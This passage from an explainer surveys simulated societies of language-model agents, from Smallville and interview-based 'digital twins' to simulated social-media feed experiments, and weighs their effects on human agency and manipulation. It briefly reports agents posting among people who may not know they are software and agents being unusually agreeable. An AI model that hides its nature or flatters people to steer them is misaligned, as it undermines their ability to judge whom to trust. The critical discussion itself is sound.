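# Simulated societies of language-model agents and their effects on human agency

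## What these societies are and what human agency means

A simulated society of language-model agents is a population of AI programs that exchange messages and retain something from each exchange. Researchers build them to test theories about how opinions spread among people, compare social media feed designs, and learn how AI systems behave in groups. Other populations run on open platforms, and some agents join discussions with people who may not know they are talking to software. The best-known early example had 25 agents. AgentSociety, one of the platforms that Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) review in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, runs more than 10,000.

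Human agency is people's capacity to form beliefs and aims for their own reasons and to act on them effectively. Agent societies can affect it because people rely on others' opinions when they make up their minds, and these societies can imitate those opinions, filter them, or add many more. How much this matters in a given case depends on easily overlooked details of how the society is built.

### How an agent society runs

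A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it keeps no record of earlier conversations and does nothing until somebody sends it text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect of its actions and adapts. It explains that a language model can be made into an agent by adding a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the text the model receives, processes the answer, carries out whatever action the answer specifies, and starts the loop again. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, given a role, a memory and a set of allowed actions, decides what to do next. Many such agents work alone for a single user, writing code or searching the web. In an agent society, many agents take one another's outputs as inputs over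 many rounds.

The role is often a persona, a description of the person the agent has to act as, such as a 58-year-old bus driver who seldom votes and distrusts the council. The persona is usually a paragraph at the start of the text given to the model, though some developers train the model on suitable material instead. Personas are easy to write individually, but it is harder to write a thousand that together represent a population, as Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. A researcher who draws age, job and politics separately from census tables can match every table and still produce combinations that hardly exist, such as teenage surgeons.

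Suppose a simulated town has three agents, Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada's memory contains a false rumour that the bridge will close on Monday. Cleo has the persona of a council engineer, and its memory contains the repair schedule, which shows the bridge staying open. Ben has no information either way. Saying that an agent "believes" the rumour is shorthand for the agent storing the claim in its memory as true and repeating it.

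A turn begins when the scheduler, which decides which agent acts when, picks an agent, say Cleo. The exposure rule, which determines what messages each agent sees, selects Ada's post about the bridge. The harness combines Cleo's persona, some relevant memories, Ada's post and a list of allowed actions into one text and sends it to the model. It puts the model's reply on the town's message board, which is part of the environment, and adds a line to Cleo's memory about what Cleo read and wrote. Then the scheduler picks again. Memory designs vary, and the most famous comes from Smallville, the town of 25 agents.

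Suppose the model behind all three agents accepts a claim if nothing contradicts it, and accepts a contradiction if it comes with a reason. The scheduler calls Ada, Cleo, Ben and then Ada again. Under one exposure rule, every agent reads every post. Under the other, each agent reads only posts by agents it follows. Ada and Ben follow each other, Cleo follows both, and nobody follows Cleo.

| Turn | Every agent reads every post | Each agent reads only those it follows |
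|---|---|---|
| Ada | Posts the rumour | Posts the rumour |
| Cleo | Replies that the schedule keeps the bridge open | Replies that the schedule keeps the bridge open |
| Ben | Reads both posts and accepts the correction | Reads Ada's post only, accepts the rumour and repeats it |
| Ada | Reads the correction and drops the rumour | Reads Ben's post and takes it as confirmation |
| Believers at the end | None | Ada and Ben |

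Both columns have the same personas, memories, model and order of turns. The correction also exists in both, but nobody who needs it reads it in the right-hand one. Li and Tao complain that simulations often treat information as known to the agents once it is somewhere in the system. The apparent confirmation in Ada's last turn is Ada's own rumour coming back.

The order in which the scheduler calls the agents can also change the result. If every agent again reads everything, but Ben is called before Cleo, Ben sees the rumour without a correction. After three turns Ada and Ben both believe it, but two turns later neither does. A researcher who stopped the run after three turns would conclude that the town believes rumours.

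Li and Tao write all this down as a Markov game: a setting with several decision-makers in which the next state depends only on the present state and on what they do now, so that anything from the past that still matters has to sit in a memory or in the environment. Their version makes exposure and scheduling explicit. At step $t$ the exposure rule produces an observation $o_t^i$ for each agent $i$, and the scheduler returns the set of agents that may act. Each of those draws an action from its language model,

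$$a_t^i \sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i),$$

where $m_t^i$ is the agent's mental state (its memory, beliefs and preferences) and $\ell_i$ covers the version of the model, the wording of the prompt and the tools available. One function then updates the mental states and another moves the environment and the network on to step $t+1$. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is a random draw. A real Ben, given identical text twice, might believe the rumour once and doubt it once, which is why a single run proves little. The definition also includes the starting conditions (who exists, who knows whom, who knows what) and the rewards and penalties that attach to actions.

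Li and Tao acknowledge that their formalism doesn't guarantee realism. It is useful because it separates the assumptions, so that somebody can inspect and change each one alone. They are arguing against the view, which has serious defenders, that realistic group behaviour would follow if the individual agents were sufficiently like people. The bridge example partly supports them, since no improvement to Ben's model would have shown it Cleo's correction. But a more sceptical Ben might have asked Ada for a source. Both the agent's model and the feed matter, and a result that somebody credits to the agents' "social behaviour" may come from the feed.

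### What came before

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In traditional ones, each agent follows a rule that fits into a line or two of code. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods appear even though every household would accept a mixed one.

Models of opinion go further in the same direction and reduce a person's view to a number or a yes or no. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, review several decades of them. In the voter model a randomly chosen person copies a randomly chosen neighbour, over and over. If everyone can meet everyone, the chance that "yes" ends up unanimous equals the share of people who started with it. In the DeGroot model each person moves to a weighted average of other people's opinions and their own,

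$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to one. Where influence can travel between any two people, even by a roundabout path, the group settles on a single number. To get lasting disagreement, modellers let people ignore views too far from their own. The Hegselmann–Krause rule, which another survey with the same main title, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), sets out, averages only the opinions within a fixed distance. Put three people at 20, 40 and 90 on a scale of 100. With a distance of 30, the first two meet at 30 and the third stays at 90 for good. With a distance of 60, all three arrive at about 48 in two steps.

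Small rules can have large effects in these models. In one that Starnini and colleagues describe, people meet in random groups of four and everyone adopts the group's majority view, with ties going to the status quo. A reform then needs more than 77 per cent initial support to win everyone over. A rumour can spread through a single contact, whereas changing an opinion often takes several people who agree with one another, a distinction from the review that also fits the bridge example.

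Language gives the agents' opinions content. Starnini and colleagues note that the older models have largely been unable to represent opinions in the everyday sense, a page of text with reasons in it. In a numerical model, Cleo's correction would be a number that shifts Ben's number, and the repair schedule would make no difference. An LLM agent can respond to the schedule, but it can also misread it, change the subject or invent a second bridge. An early hybrid used the language model GPT-2 to put the agents' opinions into words and to interpret those of others, while rules of the older kind, including the one about ignoring distant views, still updated the opinions. In later designs, the language model often does the updating as well. Nobody wrote the rule by which such an agent changes its mind, and nobody can derive a threshold like the 77 per cent from it. Whether the agent changes its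 mind in the way a person does is much disputed.

### Three uses that people confuse

When an agent society simulates humans, each agent stands in for a person, and the researcher wants to learn about people. The agents' behavior is evidence only to the extent that people in the same position would behave similarly.

Other researchers study AI populations for their own sake. Shopping assistants that deal with one another, or agents that have to coordinate on a task, may develop collective patterns of behavior that are worth understanding even if no human group would share them. Such studies don't need to compare agents with people, but their results hold only for the models and settings tested.

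People also place agents in forums, work teams and comment sections alongside humans. How closely these agents resemble humans matters less than how they affect them, because an agent may change a reader's mind even if it argues in a way no human would.

Suppose 100 agents discuss a new tax and 90 end up in favour. If the agents stand in for citizens, the result is a guess about citizens, and possibly a poor one. If the agents are the subject of the study, the result is a fact about how this model behaves in a crowd. If the discussion takes place on a local news site, real residents will read the 90 comments and may take them for what the town thinks. These readings are easy to confuse. Li and Tao mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where reports that agents had created governments and a religion encouraged the inference that putting role-playing agents in a network is enough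 to produce a society.

### Human agency

Philosophers usually describe autonomy as the effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense one's own. Autonomy can be limited externally, as when a prisoner has little power to act on her own convictions, or internally, as when someone acts on a belief that a con artist planted.

What makes a belief one's own is contested. People get most of what they know from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends, so a belief can be one's own even if others influenced it. On procedural accounts, a belief is a person's own if she could examine how she acquired it and still endorse it. Substantive accounts add conditions on content, so a desire to be enslaved, for example, could never count as autonomous, however calmly someone endorsed it. The procedural test is more useful for agent societies because it concerns how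 someone acquired a belief, which is what an exposure rule changes.

Coeckelbergh's *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) focuses on one part of agency, people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists, adopted their belief in white superiority, and later learns that it has no scientific basis. He describes three ways AI could make it harder for her to change her mind. Propagandists can use it to find and target her. Personalised feeds can leave her in a bubble where she rarely meets another view, even if nobody intends this. AI also tends to offer statistics by default, so she may find a correlation between skin colour and success in her society and mistake it for a reason to keep her old belief.

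Claire is still free to think otherwise, but Coeckelbergh argues that keeping her belief takes no effort, while revising it takes more than it otherwise would. This is more plausible than the claim that AI controls minds, but it is also harder to test, and a thought experiment cannot show how much extra effort is needed. Claire's home town made her belief hard to revise long before any algorithm did, and the same technology can give her access to counter-evidence. Coeckelbergh grants that wider access to information can expand agency in some ways. He also stresses that this kind of agency is social. Claire depends on others for what she knows, so she needs some way to judge whom to trust.

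The definition of human agency given at the start raises four questions. People can believe something for their own reasons only if they can weigh where it came from, and they can act with effect only if they have some control over what happens next.

One question about human agency is whether people can tell whom they are dealing with. For example, someone in a parents' forum may present herself as a mother and recommend a brand of baby milk. Her advice is useful if she is a mother, but much less so if the manufacturer pays her.

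It matters whether the views people encounter are independent, because agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence. If five friends praise a restaurant but four have never been there and are repeating the fifth, the listener has only one first-hand opinion. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each source is right 60 per cent of the time. If five sources judge separately and agree, their answer is about 88 per cent likely to be correct. If four of them copy the fifth, it is only 60 per cent likely to be correct, even though the listener hears five sources agree in both cases.

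Human agency depends partly on whether people shape the outcome. If a bus company asks passengers to comment on a new route after it has printed the timetables, their comments make no difference to the route, even if they know exactly whom they are writing to and have excellent reasons for their views.

Human agency depends partly on whether people can refuse or reverse a change. A patient who doubts a doctor's advice can ask for a second opinion, or stop the treatment and go back to the old one. A tenant whose landlord replaces all the door keys with a phone app can't refuse the app or go back to using a key. People need to be able to refuse in practice, which gets harder once everyone else has switched.

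The answers can differ within a single case. A clearly labeled chatbot passes the test about identity, but if a million people consult it, their opinions may be much less independent than they look.

### Influence that respects agency and influence that bypasses it

Most of the influence people have on one another does not threaten anyone's agency. When someone openly makes a good argument, the listener can examine it and reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion of this sort, but disagree about what manipulation is. A popular answer is that it bypasses a person's reasoning. In an influential version of this view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of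 it and could not easily become aware of it.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits fake accounts and secret targeting well, but it fits guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure poorly because people usually notice them. Checking whether statements are true doesn't settle what counts as manipulation either, since someone can steer a choice by selecting which true facts to present. For example, patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die.

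Every exposure rule selects in this way, because no feed can show everything at once. Selection can still be manipulative even though it is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about framing, using the example of a packed underground train. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an operator who buries Cleo's correction to keep the rumour going does something different from one who sorts posts by date and happens to bury it. The operator's intention affects the blame much more than the harm, since Ben is equally misinformed in both cases.

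The hidden-influence account suggests a practical check, which is to tell people how the influence works and see whether it still affects them. Cleo's argument from the repair schedule would still persuade people, but Ada would no longer take Ben's post as confirmation. Peer pressure often works even on people who know about it, so we also need to check whether the influence gives a person any reason that bears on the question. The hardest case is the bare fact that many others agree, which is a good reason when those others have judged for themselves but can move people just as strongly when they have not.

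## Agents modelled on people, from Smallville to Simile

### Smallville

In 2023 researchers from Stanford and Google put 25 LLM agents in a small video-game town, Smallville, for two simulated days to see whether they could behave believably for longer than a single conversation (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023, *Generative Agents*). The experiment is now dated. Its agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and simulating the two days took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars. Its memory design is still worth understanding, because the designers of every agent society have to decide what an agent remembers when it acts.

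Each agent started with a paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances. Whatever the agent then did, or perceived within a set distance, went into its memory stream, a list of time-stamped sentences in plain English. The list soon became too long to fit in the model's prompt, so a retrieval step selected which memories to include.

Retrieval scores every memory on three things. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms (cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush out on a date got 8). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the situation at hand. The software rescales each of these so that the lowest memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds them up:

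$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

Suppose Ben, from the bridge example, has read Ada's rumour and Cleo's correction and must decide whether to drive over the bridge on Monday. Each cell in the middle columns gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Ben's memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
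| Ada wrote that the bridge will close | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 3 |
| Cleo wrote that the schedule keeps it open | 48 | 0.786 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2 |
| Ben had toast | 3 | 0.985 → 0.95 | 1 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.95 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the model gets the rumour without the correction. Retrieving the rumour also makes it count as recent again, while the correction keeps getting older, so the rumour is even more likely to be retrieved next time. Retrieval therefore works like a second exposure rule inside the agent. Real prompts had room for many memories, but relevant ones were still left out. When the researchers asked an agent named Tom about a Valentine's Day party, he was unsure whether there was one, but did recall planning to discuss the election there.

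Reflection turns memories into more general conclusions. The software starts it when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and asks for three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights that cite their evidence, and stores the insights as new memories. An agent named Klaus, when choosing someone to spend an hour with, chose Maria, who shared an interest in research, but without reflection chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus met often but only in passing.

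Planning keeps behaviour consistent over a day. The model first plans the day in five to eight blocks, then breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It can revise the plan when something happens. Without a plan, when the researchers just asked the model what Klaus should do at each moment, Klaus had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

The researchers gave each of two pieces of news to one agent and interviewed all the agents at the end. News of Sam's candidacy for mayor had spread from one agent to eight (4 to 32 per cent), and news of Isabella's party from one to thirteen (4 to 52 per cent). Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from Isabella or others came to it. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

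More agents also came to know of each other. Network density, the share of all possible pairs who know of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 pairs to 222. In 453 answers about whether they knew of one another, the agents invented an acquaintance six times, or 1.3 per cent. None of the agents who said they knew about the party or the candidacy had made it up. These rates cover only whether an agent had heard of someone or something, and the details agents gave were less reliable. Isabella knew of Sam's candidacy but said there would be an announcement the next day, which nobody had mentioned. Another agent credited a neighbour named Adam Smith with writing *Wealth of Nations*.

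The 52 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it comes from one run and there was no human village to compare it with. The agents were also unusually agreeable, possibly because developers train these models to be helpful. Isabella rarely turned down suggestions, such as a Shakespeare reading at the party, and later said she was interested in English literature. News of a party may spread differently among people who are more willing to refuse. Human judges ranked individual answers from the full design above those from versions with parts of the memory removed, and above answers that paid workers had written in character. But they were ranking believability, and a believable answer may not match what a real person would say.

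### Agents built from interviews

Smallville's agents did not represent real people, so there were no correct answers to check them against. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) fixed this in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by simulating 1,052 American adults individually and comparing each simulation with the person it was based on. The latest results, from a revised version of the paper, come from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

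Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed an existing script and improvised follow-up questions. The script began with the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as experiences of arrest. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments that other researchers had published. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

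To simulate someone, the researchers put the transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both into the prompt, held back the question they were testing, and told the model to answer as that person. The simulation had no town or memory stream, and the simulated people did not interact with each other.

Participants who took the General Social Survey again two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, so a simulation should not be expected to match every answer. Normalised accuracy divides the simulation's match rate by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her simulation matches 60, its normalised accuracy is 75 per cent. The last column below divides the average match rate by the average repeat rate.

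| How the answer was chosen | Matches the person's answer | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Everyone gets the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The original version of the study became known for a normalised figure of 85 per cent, which Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* lists among its key takeaways. Giving everyone the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of any individual, already reaches 75 per cent, so the 85 per cent figure shows less knowledge of each participant than it seems to. A better measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency a simulation closes. Demographics close about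 a twentieth of the gap, an interview half, and the interview and survey together two-thirds. Rich data therefore help, but the usual paragraph-long persona probably doesn't, since personas that participants wrote about themselves scored 59.7 per cent.

Part of the gain comes from looking up answers. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that duplicated the interview script. For about four in ten, they contain information from which the model can reason; for example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of the transcript.

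The agents did worse on the economic games. No version of the prompt predicted people's choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice, and interviews did not help. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. People may describe their values fully in an interview and still behave differently when money is at stake.

### One person's answers and a whole society

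A simulator that predicts individuals more accurately than another can be less accurate about the population as a whole. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want a bypass and 40 don't. A simulator that answers yes for everybody gets 60 residents right but reports unanimous support. One that answers yes for 60 residents chosen at random gets the total exactly right, but gets only 52 residents right on average.

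Park and colleagues found that their simulated people were too alike. When the agents were given only demographics, their answers had 70 per cent of the spread of the real ones, and when they were given interviews and surveys, 87 per cent. The agents also held fewer opinions at odds with their ideology than real conservatives and liberals do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 for agents given demographics and 0.38 for those given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.26 for the participants.

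In the five experiments, simulations built from the richest data overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for those built from demographics. They got the order of the effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are very few for calculating a correlation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a similar gap for Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for simulating more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Simulations from the dataset had a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects its creators tested.

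Even if a simulated sample has the right averages and spread, we can learn little from it about what happens once people talk to one another, as the bridge example showed. Unlike Smallville's agents, the 1,052 agents in the interview study were based on real people, but they did not talk to one another. Putting them in a town together would add the conversations, but the accuracy figures above would not apply to the result, because a small bias in how agents respond to one another can build up over many rounds.

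### Simulated people for sale

Joon Sung Park, the lead author of both studies, now runs Simile, a Palo Alto company that sells access to simulated people. Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who also worked on both studies, co-founded it. On 30 July 2026 Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a $2 billion valuation, less than six months after raising $100 million, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Clients use a web page to choose a population and run a simulation on it. Simile's rivals include Aaru, Helm, Artificial Societies and Rehearsals.

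In 2025 the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to study how to get people to take their medicine, since millions of patients never fill their prescriptions. CVS's investment arm also took part in the July funding round, so the company's use of the twins is weaker evidence of their quality than an independent customer's would be.

Simile says that it built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and has since added input from a few million, through the polling company Gallup and other partners. The method is nearly the same as the Stanford study's, but the interviews are presumably different, because Park and colleagues state that Stanford holds their data and that participants consented only to academic research. They also disclose their stakes in Simile, and note that they collected the data before the company existed but revised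 the paper afterwards.

Simile's head of product told the New York Times that its responses are 85 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*, points out that these figures are the company's own and that the premise is contested. The figures also lack a baseline. If "accurate" means normalised accuracy of the Stanford kind, a customer would need to subtract what the most common answer would have scored. Park's statement, which SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated, that the model correctly forecast eight of ten analyst questions on a simulated earnings call also needs a baseline, because a decent finance director might forecast several of those questions unaided.

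Outside tests of similar methods are mostly discouraging, though they used systems other than Simile's. The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, ran one such test. Its report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), concludes that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and make especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

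Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system named THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Customers have little reason to pay for approval figures that pollsters already publish, so the larger errors fall on the questions where they would need the system more. Verasight sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result. THESEUS also pulled every party group towards an even split, which differs from Pew's results. If one system exaggerates differences and another flattens them, no standard correction will work for both.

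In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared synthetic data with polling averages in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polls, a modest difference given how cheap synthetic data is.

Adding agents does little to reduce the error, because they mostly repeat what the same model already produces. When Verasight went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Simile nonetheless charges more for larger panels of agents, as Park told the New York Times.

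Repeating a study with language models does not ensure that the results match people's answers either. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both people and several language models. The research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026) reports in *Consistently Wrong* that the artificial samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing people's answers.

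### Being simulated instead of asked

The case for simulated respondents starts from the fact that people are seldom consulted, partly because surveys are expensive. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an essay by a machine learning researcher. A bus company won't pay that for each of twenty draft timetables. It could test all twenty on simulated night-shift workers, parents and wheelchair users, find that three would leave hospital cleaners without a bus at 5 a.m., and show the rest to real passengers. Those passengers would then have more influence than if they had seen one finished draft. Park and colleagues recommended roughly this approach in 2023, suggesting agents for early prototypes or for tests that would be risky with people. But they also wrote that agents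 "should never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design.

That case depends on the simulation being accurate about people whom planners tend to overlook. The interview study offers some encouraging evidence. The gap in accuracy between political groups was 7.9 points for agents built from demographics and 5.2 for agents built from interviews and surveys, which matches the gap in how consistent people's own answers were. But researchers have to interview overlooked people first, and those who are hard to survey seem to be hard to interview too. Adults without a high school diploma made up 2.3 per cent of the study's sample, against a target of 10.6 per cent.

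The objection is that companies will skip the second step, because a simulated answer looks like a real one. A person taking a survey can say that the question is badly framed, refuse to reply because she dislikes the company asking, or think it over and come back with a different view. A simulation answers whatever the client asks, from a record that stops on the day of the interview. The two-week benchmark counts changed answers as unreliability, which is reasonable over a fortnight, but over five years many answers will change because people have learned something. The Pew Research Center allows that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but still regards asking real people as a core philosophical point of polling, so better accuracy would not meet this objection. Even if a forecast of a town's vote were perfect, cancelling the election would take away the residents'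 control over the outcome.

The Stanford participants consented to take part and received $60. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that an agent modelled on a person is like a self-portrait and should belong to that person, as genomic data should. The team kept the agents out of public use and set up a log where participants could see what their agents were doing.

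Other developers build agents from material that people produced for different purposes. *InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real individuals from archived interviews in the public domain. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study*, a sales brochure, advertises anonymised twins based on the observed behaviour of more than 100 million American adults. Someone who gave a magazine interview in 2015 almost certainly did not agree to have a model answer new questions in their name indefinitely. Even people who agree to answer a company's survey do not automatically give it permission to have a model answer future surveys for them.

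Individual permission also protects people less than it seems to. The comparison with genomes holds in a way Park may not have intended, because a person's genome reveals a good deal about relatives who never took a test. If enough widowed farmers in Iowa agree to be interviewed, a company can make a fair guess about one who declined, and she has no way to withdraw from the group the model describes.

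Companies can also use simulations to find out what influences people. Park says of simulating the world that "you can basically test out countless interventions". Getting patients to take their medicine is a good aim, and a simulation might show that a message about side effects works because patients were worried about them. It might also show that shaming patients works. The check from the previous section is whether a message would still persuade patients who knew how CVS had chosen it, and the one about side effects probably would.

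The known weaknesses of simulated people offer only limited protection against their use in testing persuasive messages. A council that wants to know how many residents object to a plan needs an accurate number, which simulations can't reliably provide. A marketer with a thousand draft messages only needs to know which ones work best. In the interview study, the simulations exaggerated the effects almost fivefold but still ranked them nearly correctly. If that holds beyond five experiments, simulated respondents will be good enough for choosing messages well before they can reliably measure public opinion.

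## Simulated social media and the control of what agents see

Agents on a simulated social media platform read one another's posts, unlike Simile's simulated customers, who answer a client's questions without seeing one another's answers. The rule that decides which posts each agent sees can therefore affect every opinion that forms on the platform. A researcher can change this rule and run the same population again. Outsiders can't do this on a real platform, and platform companies have been restricting researchers' access to their data.

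### A platform with 500 users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether design changes could reduce the political harms that people blame on social media. Their platform has 500 users, all run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The users' personas come from the American National Election Studies, a survey of American voters, and include age, income, religion, party and ideology. A language model added an occupation and hobbies to turn each persona into a short biography.

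A run lasts 10,000 steps, or about 20 turns per user. At each step the scheduler picks a random user, who may post about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody. The exposure rule gives the user a timeline of ten posts. Five come from accounts the user follows, and five come from strangers, favoring posts with many reposts.

Half of every timeline on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform favours popular posts, so their claim that the platform's problems arise without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. But the platform lacks the complex ranking of commercial feeds, which predict what each user will react to.

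To measure echo chambers, they counted follows across party lines ($E$, for external) and within a party ($I$, for internal), and combined them in the E–I index:

$$\text{E–I index} = \frac{E-I}{E+I}.$$

The index is −1 if everyone follows only members of their own party. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of follows were within a party.

They measured inequality of attention with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one user has nearly everything. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts.

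The evidence that more extreme users reach more people is much weaker. The correlation between users' partisanship and their follower counts was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower counts. The correlation between partisanship and reposts was 0.09. Both correlations were close to zero in one of the five runs.

### Six changes to the platform

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed, again with five runs each.

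| Change | Highest follower count | Highest repost count | Party divide and extreme users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | E–I index −0.84, slight advantage for extreme users |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | 57 | Divide remains, larger advantage for extreme users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable change |
| Favour posts by political opponents | 188 | 181 | Little change |
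| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | E–I index −0.74, much smaller advantage for extreme users |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | Little change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

The chronological feed did the most to spread attention evenly. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Users still had 6.9 followers on average, but followers were less concentrated on a few accounts because popular posts no longer got extra exposure. Much of the original inequality therefore came from the baseline's simple ranking. The chronological feed also strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when ranking doesn't filter the posts around them, but they did not test this.

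Bridging, which favours empathetic and well-reasoned posts, was the only change that clearly weakened the advantage of extreme users. It also raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%. But one of the five unmodified runs reached the same level (an E–I index of −0.74), so chance may explain some of that improvement. Bridging concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts, which made inequality slightly worse.

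Agents who saw more posts by opponents kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower counts made agents less selective about whom they followed, and the follow rate rose from 73.6 to 81.5 per cent. The reasons agents gave for their choices suggest that they had been using the counts to judge who was influential.

Larooij and Törnberg regard these effects as upper bounds, because they made each change more drastic than a company would accept. But the four changes to the feed applied only to the five posts from strangers, which made up half the timeline. Changing the whole feed might have larger effects.

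### How reposts build the network

They attribute the modest results to the way reposting builds the network of followers, which continues even when the platform chooses better posts from strangers. Suppose Ben follows Ada, and Ada reposts an angry post about the council by Dan, a stranger to Ben. Ben likes it and follows Dan. Dan's posts can then fill the places in Ben's timeline for accounts he follows, and Ben can repost them. If Ada had reposted Cleo's bridge repair schedule instead, Ben would have discovered Cleo. Users' angry reposts therefore determine whom their followers discover, and so what those followers later read and repost.

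The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly because none of the six changes removes the loop. Researchers could test it by hiding the original author of every repost, or by making agents repost at random, and checking whether the party divide shrinks.

The experiment shows that echo chambers and very unequal attention can arise from posting, reposting, following and a simple feed, if users behave like these agents. It can't show that real platforms are beyond repair, because real users may behave differently. In the Stanford interview study, agents with thin personas held attitudes that matched their ideology far more closely than real people's did, and users like that would sort themselves by party too readily. Larooij and Törnberg found the same patterns with two other language models, so the results are less likely to come from a quirk of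 GPT-4o-mini, but all three models could share a bias. The simulation also doesn't include whether people enjoy the platform, and no agent gets bored and quits. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point.

Other evidence is more hopeful. In an earlier simulation, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg and other colleagues found that a feed favouring posts with likes from both political sides led to less toxic, more constructive conversation. This doesn't contradict the later result, since agents can be polite to opponents without following them. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a test of two feed algorithms with real users on Bluesky around the 2024 American election. Ranking by engagement amplified moral and emotional content and content about people's own group, while the alternative offered hope of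 a less hostile feed. Feeds therefore affect how hostile a platform is, even if the party divide also has other causes.

### From 500 agents to a billion

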